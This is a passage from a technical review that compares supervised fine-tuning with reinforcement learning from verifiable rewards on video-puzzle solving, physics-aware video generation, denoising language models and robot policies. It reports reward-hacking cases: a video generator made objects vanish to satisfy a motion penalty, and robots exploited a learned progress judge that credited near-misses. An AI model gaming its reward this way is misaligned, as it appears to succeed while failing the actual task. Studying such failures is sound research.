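| 3D maze | 43.1% | 50.0% | 79.2% | 79.2% |
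| Sokoban | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The RLVR model did better on regular and 3D mazes, but on Trapfield its score fell from 90.3% with the familiar texture to zero. Its two columns are identical for every puzzle, both on this measure and on the paper's other three. The SFT model's columns differ, so the duplication is probably a copying error, and only one of the textures may have real results.

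Transfer between kinds of puzzle was even weaker. After RLVR on 3D mazes, the model matched the reference route on 6.9% of irregular mazes and on none of the regular mazes or Sokoban puzzles. These results don't fit well with the claim that SFT memorises and reinforcement learning generalises.

### Better SFT on the same puzzles

In *ViDecide* (November 2026), Zhang, Gao and colleagues used the same puzzles and base model as VideoRLVR. They counted a video as a success only if every move obeyed the rules and the puzzle was solved. With conventional SFT, in which the model generates all the frames together, they reached 50.8% on Sokoban after ten passes over the data. Zhu and colleagues had reached 2.7% after ten passes and 6.1% with RLVR. On Maze, every version Zhang and colleagues trained exceeded 98%.

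They trained a separate model for each puzzle, used smaller images and changed the noise levels used in training, so it is hard to say which difference mattered most. But better SFT clearly improved scores on Maze and Sokoban far more than VideoRLVR's reinforcement learning did. VideoRLVR's starting scores were low because of its particular SFT recipe, and models can learn more by imitation than those scores suggest.

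FlowFree remained at 1.1% with conventional SFT, so Zhang and colleagues redesigned the training. Their model generates one short segment at a time, with the finished segments as context, and ends with a red-bordered frame when it has solved the puzzle. It therefore has to complete each move before starting the next, just as a language model generates one token at a time.

They also moved more of the training to high noise levels. At low noise, the next state of the puzzle is already visible in the noisy picture, so the model only has to clean it up. At high noise, it has to work out the move. If the original schedule would pick the noise level t′, the new one uses

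$$t = \frac{s\,t'}{1+(s-1)\,t'}$$

With s = 10, a noise level of 0.5 becomes 0.91. Setting s to 1 leaves the original schedule unchanged, and Wan's default is 5.

| SFT design | FlowFree | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|
| All frames together, s = 10 | 1.1% | 50.8% |
| One segment at a time, s = 1 | 46.8% | 68.4% |
| One segment at a time, s = 5 | 73.5% | 79.6% |
| One segment at a time, s = 10 | 77.9% | 83.0% |

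More training could not replace the change in noise levels. On FlowFree, ten passes with s = 1 gave 46.8%, while five passes with s = 10 gave 69.4%.

All four versions learned from the same solutions, so the differences probably don't come from a better grasp of what a solution looks like. The conventional version failed mostly by making illegal moves. The version trained one segment at a time had learned the rules from SFT and rarely made such moves. The redesigned model also solved puzzles larger than any in its training data, including 51% of Sokoban puzzles with four boxes and 37% of those with five, compared with 0% and 2% for the conventional version.

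The premise that SFT mainly teaches format is therefore false for these puzzles. Zhu and colleagues were right that their SFT model often imitated the look of a solution while breaking the rules, but this was a weakness of their set-up, not of imitation in general. A more direct test would repeat Misra and colleagues' experiment with videos of wrong solutions.

### Broader SFT data

Alternatively, SFT on a few kinds of puzzle may be too narrow, and broader data might make reinforcement learning unnecessary. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* provides a million training videos covering 100 tasks. It fine-tunes a larger Wan model on increasing amounts of this data and measures partial-credit scores from 0 to 1.

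| Training videos | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.412 | 0.329 |
| 100,000 | 0.701 | 0.545 |
| 200,000 | 0.767 | 0.611 |
| 400,000 | 0.771 | 0.593 |
| 500,000 | 0.760 | 0.610 |
| People | 0.960 | 0.988 |

SFT improved even the tasks that were missing from the training data, but the gains stopped at around 200,000 videos. Some of the improvement was closer to format than to reasoning. The base model often changed the background or the objects during a task, which makes a video impossible to check, and SFT taught it to keep the rest of the scene unchanged. This is much like teaching a language model to put its answer where a verifier can extract it.

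Training on more varied tasks improved the model further. Xu and colleagues doubled the number of tasks to 300 and trained the same Wan model on 250 of them. It beat the version trained on the earlier suite on all seven outside benchmarks, but the gains varied widely. The score rose from 18.1 to 38.2 on V-ReasonBench and from 65.9 to 66.2 on RISE-Video. The new model was also trained on more than twice as many videos, but the earlier plateau suggests that variety contributed more than quantity.

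However, these scores overstate how often a model solves a whole problem. Zhang and colleagues tested the model from the first suite on six planning tasks, including sliding puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi, and it solved 11.3% even when minor errors were forgiven. The same model solved none of VideoRLVR's Sokoban puzzles in either team's tests. The redesigned SFT reached 74.8% on the planning tasks under a strict standard, but it had trained only on those six tasks. Broader data helps a conventional generator on unfamiliar tasks, but it hasn't made long solutions reliable.

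### RLVR after stronger SFT

Xu and colleagues also ran the control missing from VideoRLVR's transfer test. After SFT on the 250 tasks, they trained separate copies of the 5-billion-parameter Wan model on the same 50,000 additional examples, which covered 50 familiar tasks and none of the new ones.

| Further training | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.641 | 0.300 |
| SFT | 0.679 | 0.328 |
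| RLVR | 0.719 | 0.377 |
| RLVR with Flow-GRPO's sampler | 0.668 | 0.340 |
| Reinforcement learning with a vision-language judge | 0.671 | 0.345 |

RLVR raised the score on new tasks by 0.077, nearly three times as much as further SFT did. This is better evidence for transfer than VideoRLVR's own comparison. However, the earlier SFT on 250 tasks had raised the score more, from 0.122 to 0.300.

The advantage depended on how the sampler added noise. With Flow-GRPO's sampler, RLVR was no better overall than further SFT. Small amounts of its noise tended to change how a video looked but not the decision it showed, such as which way to turn in a maze, and larger amounts ruined the picture. The other RLVR run used Wang and Yu's sampler, which allowed more varied decisions while keeping the videos clean.

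Zhang and colleagues got a less favourable result for GRPO. Starting from their best SFT models, they gave each method the same training budget and rewarded only full success. They also made harder sets of FlowFree and Sokoban puzzles.

| Further training | FlowFree | Hard FlowFree | Sokoban | Hard Sokoban | Planning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9% | 44.8% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 74.8% |
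| SFT on expert videos | 75.5% | 48.6% | 85.5% | 59.6% | 74.2% |
| Flow-GRPO | 72.9% | 47.0% | 80.6% | 45.4% | 73.2% |
| Rejection sampling | 83.2% | 50.2% | 90.1% | 61.6% | 79.8% |
| Corrective fine-tuning | 84.4% | 52.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% | 82.2% |

Flow-GRPO lowered four of the five scores, while rejection sampling raised all five. In Flow-GRPO's image experiments, Flow-GRPO had done better than rejection sampling. Zhang and colleagues argue that a single reward is too noisy for a long video in which only a few moves are wrong. Their budget may also have been too small for GRPO, and they had an interest in promoting their own method.

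That method, corrective fine-tuning, goes back to a point shortly before the mistake in a failed video. The model generates other continuations from there, and the verifier picks out those that succeed. Training then teaches the model to produce the right move from the noise that had led to the wrong one. At 149 points in Sokoban where a failed video and a successful one had diverged, the model chose the successful move 43.8% of the time before this training and 67.9% afterwards. The model could already make the right move at those points, so this is a gain in reliability.

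An exact solver could correct every failed FlowFree video, about three times as many as the model could correct by trying again. But training on the solver's corrections reduced success to 48.2%, while training on the model's own raised it to 84.4%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the solver's corrections differing too much from the model's own videos.

Both studies support a version of the premise that RLVR optimises correctness. Selecting or rewarding a model's own videos based on a correctness check improved the model more than further imitation did. But the improvement did not always come from GRPO, and in Wan-R1 the reward made the agent follow one particular route more closely without making it reach the goal more often.

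### What pretraining contributes

The account also says that pretraining supplies the competence. The 5-billion-parameter Wan model solved none of VideoRLVR's puzzles before SFT, but a few attempts per puzzle can't show whether it would ever succeed. Zhang and colleagues provide stronger evidence by training a 132-million-parameter model on the puzzle videos without pretraining. It solved 58.6% of the FlowFree puzzles and 73.8% of the Sokoban puzzles. The pretrained Wan model, about 38 times as large, reached 77.9% and 83.0% with the same SFT design. Most of the competence for these puzzles could therefore come from the example solutions.

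Newer video generators don't automatically acquire this ability either. In small samples of 20 to 30 puzzles, ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 solved none of the FlowFree puzzles and 5% of the Sokoban puzzles.

Pretraining seems to help much more with simple mazes. *Learning via Self-Consistency for Diffusion-based Video Reasoning* (Ni, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested MiniMax-H3, a 33-billion-parameter generator, on grids of 4 × 4 to 6 × 6 cells where an agent has to avoid holes. Without training on these mazes, the model found a valid route in 59.1% of attempts. Choosing the most common route among ten videos raised this to 82.2%, so the model could already solve most of the mazes, but not reliably.

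They then trained the model without reference solutions. Fine-tuning on videos that followed a widely shared route gave 66.1%. Reinforcement learning with a reward for agreeing with the most common route raised this to 95.6%, and a reward for correctness gave 98.9%. The correctness reward was an RLVR reward, although the update rule wasn't GRPO. The model trained with the agreement reward also found valid routes in 81% of attempts on larger 7 × 7 and 8 × 8 grids.

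In this experiment, competence came from pretraining and reliability from reinforcement learning, much as the common account says. On Sokoban and FlowFree, however, the model also needed SFT to become competent. The account therefore applies to video only where the base model can already solve a fair share of the problems.

Whether reinforcement learning needs SFT first also depends on how well the base model already does the task. When Liu and colleagues skipped SFT on regular mazes, the model never matched the reference route and reached the goal in only 2.8% of videos. Ni and colleagues could skip SFT when training MiniMax-H3 to mark a described object in red, because the base model already did this moderately well. Reinforcement learning alone raised the overlap with the correct region from 0.402 to 0.531, more than SFT alone did, and using both raised it to 0.582.

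## Other generators and outputs without an exact check

A program can check a path through a maze, but most requests to a video generator have no single right answer. For example, many different videos could show a snowboarder carving through fresh snow, and no program can decide which are correct. To use reinforcement learning on such requests, developers have to reward something they can measure. The table orders their options by how directly each one tests success.

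| Reward | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rule | The path reaches the goal without crossing a wall | Anything the rule leaves out, such as a change to the maze |
| Physical or geometric measurement | A falling ball accelerates steadily | Whether the video shows what the user asked for |
| Similarity to a reference | The frames resemble those of a recorded video | Other good results, and small errors that matter |
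| Learned preference | A model trained on people's choices scores the motion | Flaws that the scoring model overlooks |

Some rewards used to train image generators check the number of objects in a picture or the text on a sign. These checks are close to exact rules, but a neural network must first identify the objects or read the text.

### Laws of motion

Le, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *What about gravity in video generation?*, fine-tuned the video generator OpenSora on 50,000 simulated clips of objects falling, flying through the air or sliding on ramps. They then trained it further with a penalty for breaking a law of motion. Under constant forces an object's acceleration is constant, so its velocity v changes by the same amount from each frame to the next:

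$$v_{t+1} - 2v_t + v_{t-1} = 0$$

A separate network estimates the velocities from the frames. A ball that falls 1, 2 and then 3 pixels in successive frames satisfies the equation, since 3 − 2×2 + 1 = 0. A ball that accelerates upwards also satisfies it, and so does an empty scene, where every velocity is zero.

With this penalty alone, the generator learned to make objects vanish. Le and colleagues added a second penalty to prevent this. It compares the video's visual features with those of the simulated clip. They call it mass conservation, but it measures similarity to a reference. The table compares their method with two rewards from earlier work that also use the simulated clip as a reference.

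| Training after SFT | Position error | Velocity error | Acceleration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.110 | 0.279 | 3.32 |
| Match the reference's depth | 0.108 | 0.288 | 3.47 |
| Match the reference's motion between frames | 0.104 | 0.280 | 2.72 |
| Constant acceleration only | 0.106 | 0.274 | 2.53 |
| Constant acceleration and visual features | 0.096 | 0.263 | 3.04 |

The version that made objects vanish had the lowest acceleration error. One likely reason is that jitter inflates this error, and an object that is missing or barely moves has little jitter. A physical measurement can therefore improve while the video gets worse.

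Le and colleagues conclude that visual similarity to a reference doesn't make a generator obey the laws of motion. The depth reward result supports this, but matching the reference's motion reduced the acceleration error more than their full method did (18% versus 8%). Their method passes the gradient of the penalties directly into the generator instead of using a policy gradient, which needs only a score. It therefore isn't RLVR in the strict sense, despite the "verifiable rewards" in the paper's title.

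### Camera movement and 3D consistency

An, Kupyn and colleagues (2026), in *VGGRPO*, applied GRPO to videos of ordinary scenes, where the walls of a room may shift as the camera moves. One of their two rewards measures how smoothly the camera travels. If v is the camera's displacement between two frames, the error and the reward are

$$e = \text{mean}\left(\frac{\|v_i - v_{i-1}\|}{\|v_i\|+\|v_{i-1}\|}\right), \qquad r = \frac{1}{1+e}$$

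A camera that moves 10 cm per frame in a straight line has an error of 0 and a reward of 1. If it alternates between 5 and 15 cm, the error is 10/20 and the reward is 0.67. The same calculation applies to the camera's rotation, and the final smoothness reward averages the two.

The other reward tests whether the frames could all show the same three-dimensional scene. A reconstruction network estimates the depth of every point and combines the stationary parts of all the frames into one 3D model. The program then projects this model back into each frame and compares the resulting depths with the estimated ones. The reward depends on the three worst frames, so a brief failure lowers it even when the average is good.

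An and colleagues started from pretrained Wan models, without SFT, and used groups of 64 videos. Skipping SFT is easier here than with mazes because these rewards give even poor videos a graded score.

For comparison, they fine-tuned other copies on real videos. The epipolar error in the table comes from a standard geometric test that was not part of the reward. In a stationary scene, a point in one frame must lie on a particular line in another, and the test measures how far it is from that line. The next two columns show how often a learned judge rated each copy's motion above the original model's.

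| Training of Wan2.2-5B | Epipolar error | Motion preferred, stationary scenes | Motion preferred, moving scenes | Amount of motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.142 | – | – | 0.869 |
| SFT on real videos | 0.129 | 52.6% | 51.0% | 0.903 |
| GRPO with both rewards | 0.093 | 68.4% | 66.0% | 0.842 |

GRPO reduced the epipolar error by about a third, and SFT by 9%. On a smaller Wan model, SFT increased the error from 0.133 to 0.137, while GRPO reduced it to 0.102. A preference method trained on epipolar errors reduced it slightly further, to 0.098, so the paper's claim to beat every alternative on geometry is too broad.

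These rewards don't test whether the video matches the prompt, and they would penalize a deliberately shaky, handheld style. The amount of motion fell slightly under GRPO, and An and colleagues attribute a similar fall on another set of prompts to reduced camera jitter. The study compares SFT with GRPO but doesn't test GRPO after SFT.

### Similarity to a recorded answer

Similarity to a reference is a good test of success when only one answer is right. In *Think over Trajectories*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a video model to draw a vehicle's route on a map, given the phone masts that a device had connected to. As with mazes, the model could have a low pixel-level loss after SFT and still draw a wrong turn at a junction. They then used RLVR with rewards that compare the drawn route with the recorded one. One reward measures the distance between the two routes' end points in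 five frames spread over the video.

The vehicle took only one route, so any distance from it is an error. But for privacy reasons, the phone data had no direct link to the taxi data that supplied the routes, so the researchers paired the two by time and place. A wrong pairing would reward the wrong route.

The robot-navigation task in *Wan-R1* is different because a robot can often reach its target in several ways. Liu and colleagues gave the model a picture from a robot's camera and a description of the target, and asked for a video of the journey. The reward compares this video with one recorded as a person steered a four-legged robot to the target:

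$$r = 0.5\,r_{\text{frames}} + 0.2\,r_{\text{timing}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{ends}}$$

A fixed image network turns each frame into a list of numbers, and r_frames is the average similarity between matching frames. The timing term compares how much of the total visual change has happened by each point in the two videos. The last term averages the similarity between the two videos' first frames and the similarity between their last frames. The model can easily score well on the first-frame half because it receives the first frame as its input.

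Suppose one video follows the recorded route closely but turns towards the wrong chair at the end. It might score 0.85 for frames, 0.95 for timing and 0.85 for the ends, for a total of 0.87. Another video goes round the other side of a table and reaches the right chair. It might score 0.78, 0.90 and 0.975, for a total of 0.86, so GRPO would favour the video that turns towards the wrong chair.

Liu and colleagues call this reward verifiable because it needs no learned judge. The score is automatic and repeatable, but it measures resemblance to one successful journey, not whether the robot arrives. It also uses a learned network to compare pictures. "Reference-based" would describe the reward better. It resembles SFT more than it resembles the maze verifier, because it and SFT both reward the model for reproducing an example.

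The model still seems to have learned something useful from the reward. The benchmark reconstructs the camera's path from the generated video and measures its distance from the robot's recorded path, which the reward did not use. Training roughly halved the average and final distances compared with the base model. The trained model also had a better overall score than Wan-SFT, but the paper describes Wan-SFT as fine-tuned on mazes, so the comparison doesn't show whether SFT on the same navigation videos would have worked as well.

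### A learned motion score in Helios

Learned preferences can reward qualities that are hard to define, such as natural movement, but the results depend on what the scoring model notices. Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Helios*, tried such a reward on a 14-billion-parameter video generator and rejected it. They were distilling the generator into a version that needs 3 denoising steps instead of 50, and they multiplied the distillation loss for each video by

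$$e^{\,r/\beta}$$

where r is a learned model's score for motion quality. With β = 1, a video that scores one point higher than another counts 2.7 times as much.

Yuan and colleagues report that semantic and aesthetic scores dropped and that the videos flickered severely. But in their results table, which uses a rounded 10-point scale, semantic quality stayed at 5 and aesthetic quality at 8. The score for amount of motion rose from 6 to 10, smoothness fell from 10 to 9, and the score for staying natural over a long video fell from 7 to 4. Some of the added motion may have been flicker, since the motion score is based on changes between frames.

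This failure is not evidence against RLVR, because the reward was a learned score that didn't check correctness, and the algorithm changed the weights in a distillation loss without comparing videos made for the same prompt. Every weight is positive, so the loss gives bad videos less influence but never pushes the model away from them, as a negative advantage in GRPO would. Yuan and colleagues still suggest reinforcement learning aimed at smoothness as future work.

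### Text models that generate by denoising

Some language models generate text by denoising. They start with a row of blanks and fill them in over a series of steps, often several tokens at a time. The finished output is ordinary text, so a program can still check the answer to the baker's problem exactly. The probability of that output is harder to calculate, because the model could have filled in the blanks in many different orders.

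Developers have trained these models in the usual order, with SFT before reinforcement learning. In *DiRL* (2025), the SFT data were mathematical solutions written by a larger model, GLM-4.6. Neither stage is guaranteed to improve accuracy. In *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* (2026), SFT lowered the accuracy of both models tested, and one of the reinforcement learning runs barely changed accuracy on GSM8K, from 61.8% to 61.7%. After that run, the model solved 199 problems it had previously missed and missed 200 it had previously solved.

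The verifier was part of the problem because it accepted only the bare answer inside the answer tags, where an untuned model wrote whole sentences. Exact matching therefore rewarded 4% of the model's samples, although a more careful grader found 53% of them correct. With six samples per problem, a 4% success rate means that at most 22% of groups contain both rewarded and unrewarded samples, while a 53% rate would allow up to 97%. Teaching the model to write a bare number, or making the verifier more lenient, could have recovered much of the lost training signal.

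Another run in the same study used about one eighth as many samples as the recipe it followed, and its reward was still rising slowly at the end. The results therefore show more about the need for readable answers and enough training than about whether RLVR suits denoising models.

### Robot policies

A robot policy is a model that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. SFT trains it to copy demonstrations, usually recorded while a person controls the robot. In a simulator, a program can read every object's position and check whether the task succeeded, much as a verifier checks a solution to a maze.

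*πRL* (2025) uses a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. Reinforcement learning needs some successes to reinforce, and *πRL* found that the policy needed at least 40 demonstrations to succeed some of the time on every task. For one model, SFT alone on 58 of the 1,692 available demonstrations gave an average success rate of 57.6%.

*VLA Model Post-Training via Action-Chunked PPO and Self Behavior Cloning* (2025) compares SFT alone with SFT followed by reinforcement learning on tasks from the MetaWorld simulator.

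| Training | Average success |
|---|---|
| SFT on 10 demonstrations | 70% |
| SFT on 100 demonstrations | 89% |
| SFT on 10 demonstrations, then reinforcement learning | 93% |

Reinforcement learning more than made up for having a tenth of the demonstrations, and the robot finished its tasks in fewer steps. But the successful method kept imitating good examples throughout reinforcement learning, starting with the ten demonstrations, so the stages were less separate than the common account suggests. Standard PPO without this imitation was very unstable, and performance collapsed on roughly half the tasks.

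Outside a simulator, the success label has to come from another source. *π∗0.6* (2025) uses one label for each complete attempt. The robot loses one point for every step until it succeeds, and a failed attempt ends with a large extra penalty, so the policy learns to succeed quickly. This defines success clearly, but it only works if the labels are correct.

A learned judge can supply success labels when no exact check exists. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) trains policies inside a video generator that predicts what the robot's camera would show. It runs the same movements in a simulator and in the video generator, then trains a judge to predict from the generated video whether the movements succeeded in the simulator. This adapts the judge to the look of generated video, but some of its training labels may be wrong, because the simulated robot may grasp a cup that the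 robot in the video misses.

### A robot judge trained with RLVR

Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SOLE-R1*, used RLVR to train the judge itself. Their model watches a video of a robot, writes down what has changed since the previous moment, and estimates progress towards the goal on a scale from −100 to 100. They first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model on reasoning traces, then applied GRPO with a reward for a readable answer and an accurate estimate. For an estimate p̂ and a true value p, the accuracy reward is

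$$r_{\text{acc}} = 1.5\,e^{-|\hat p - p|/\tau}$$

If τ were 20, an estimate that was 10 points out would earn 0.91, and one that was 40 points out would earn 0.20.

In simulated videos, the true value comes from distances, such as how far an object is from its destination. Recordings of real robots have no such measurements, so Schroeder and colleagues used elapsed time, counting the halfway point of an expert's video as half the task done. Elapsed time can be a poor measure of progress. If an expert spends two thirds of a video reaching for a drawer, the robot gets credit for two thirds of the task before the drawer has moved.

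Schroeder and colleagues then trained robots from random movements, with the judge's estimates as the only reward. The robots reached at least 50% success on 24 of 40 tasks, compared with 7 when GPT-5 was the judge. Adding RLVR to SFT consistently improved results across the test environments. They attribute this to the SFT loss, which gives the progress estimate as little weight as it gives any short final answer.

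RLVR made the judge better at a task with checkable answers, but its estimates on new tasks are still learned judgements that a robot can exploit. Training the judge only on experts' videos made this reward hacking more common, because it then gave too much credit when a gripper was merely close to its target. With the full training data, the judge's failures more often came from a weak signal, where its scores correctly showed that the robot hadn't succeeded but didn't rise for small steps in the right direction.

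An imperfect judge can be more useful than an exact check when success is rare. In one cluttered scene, a pretrained robot policy completed the task in only 2% of attempts. Rewarding only success didn't help, while the judge's estimates raised the success rate to a median of 12%.
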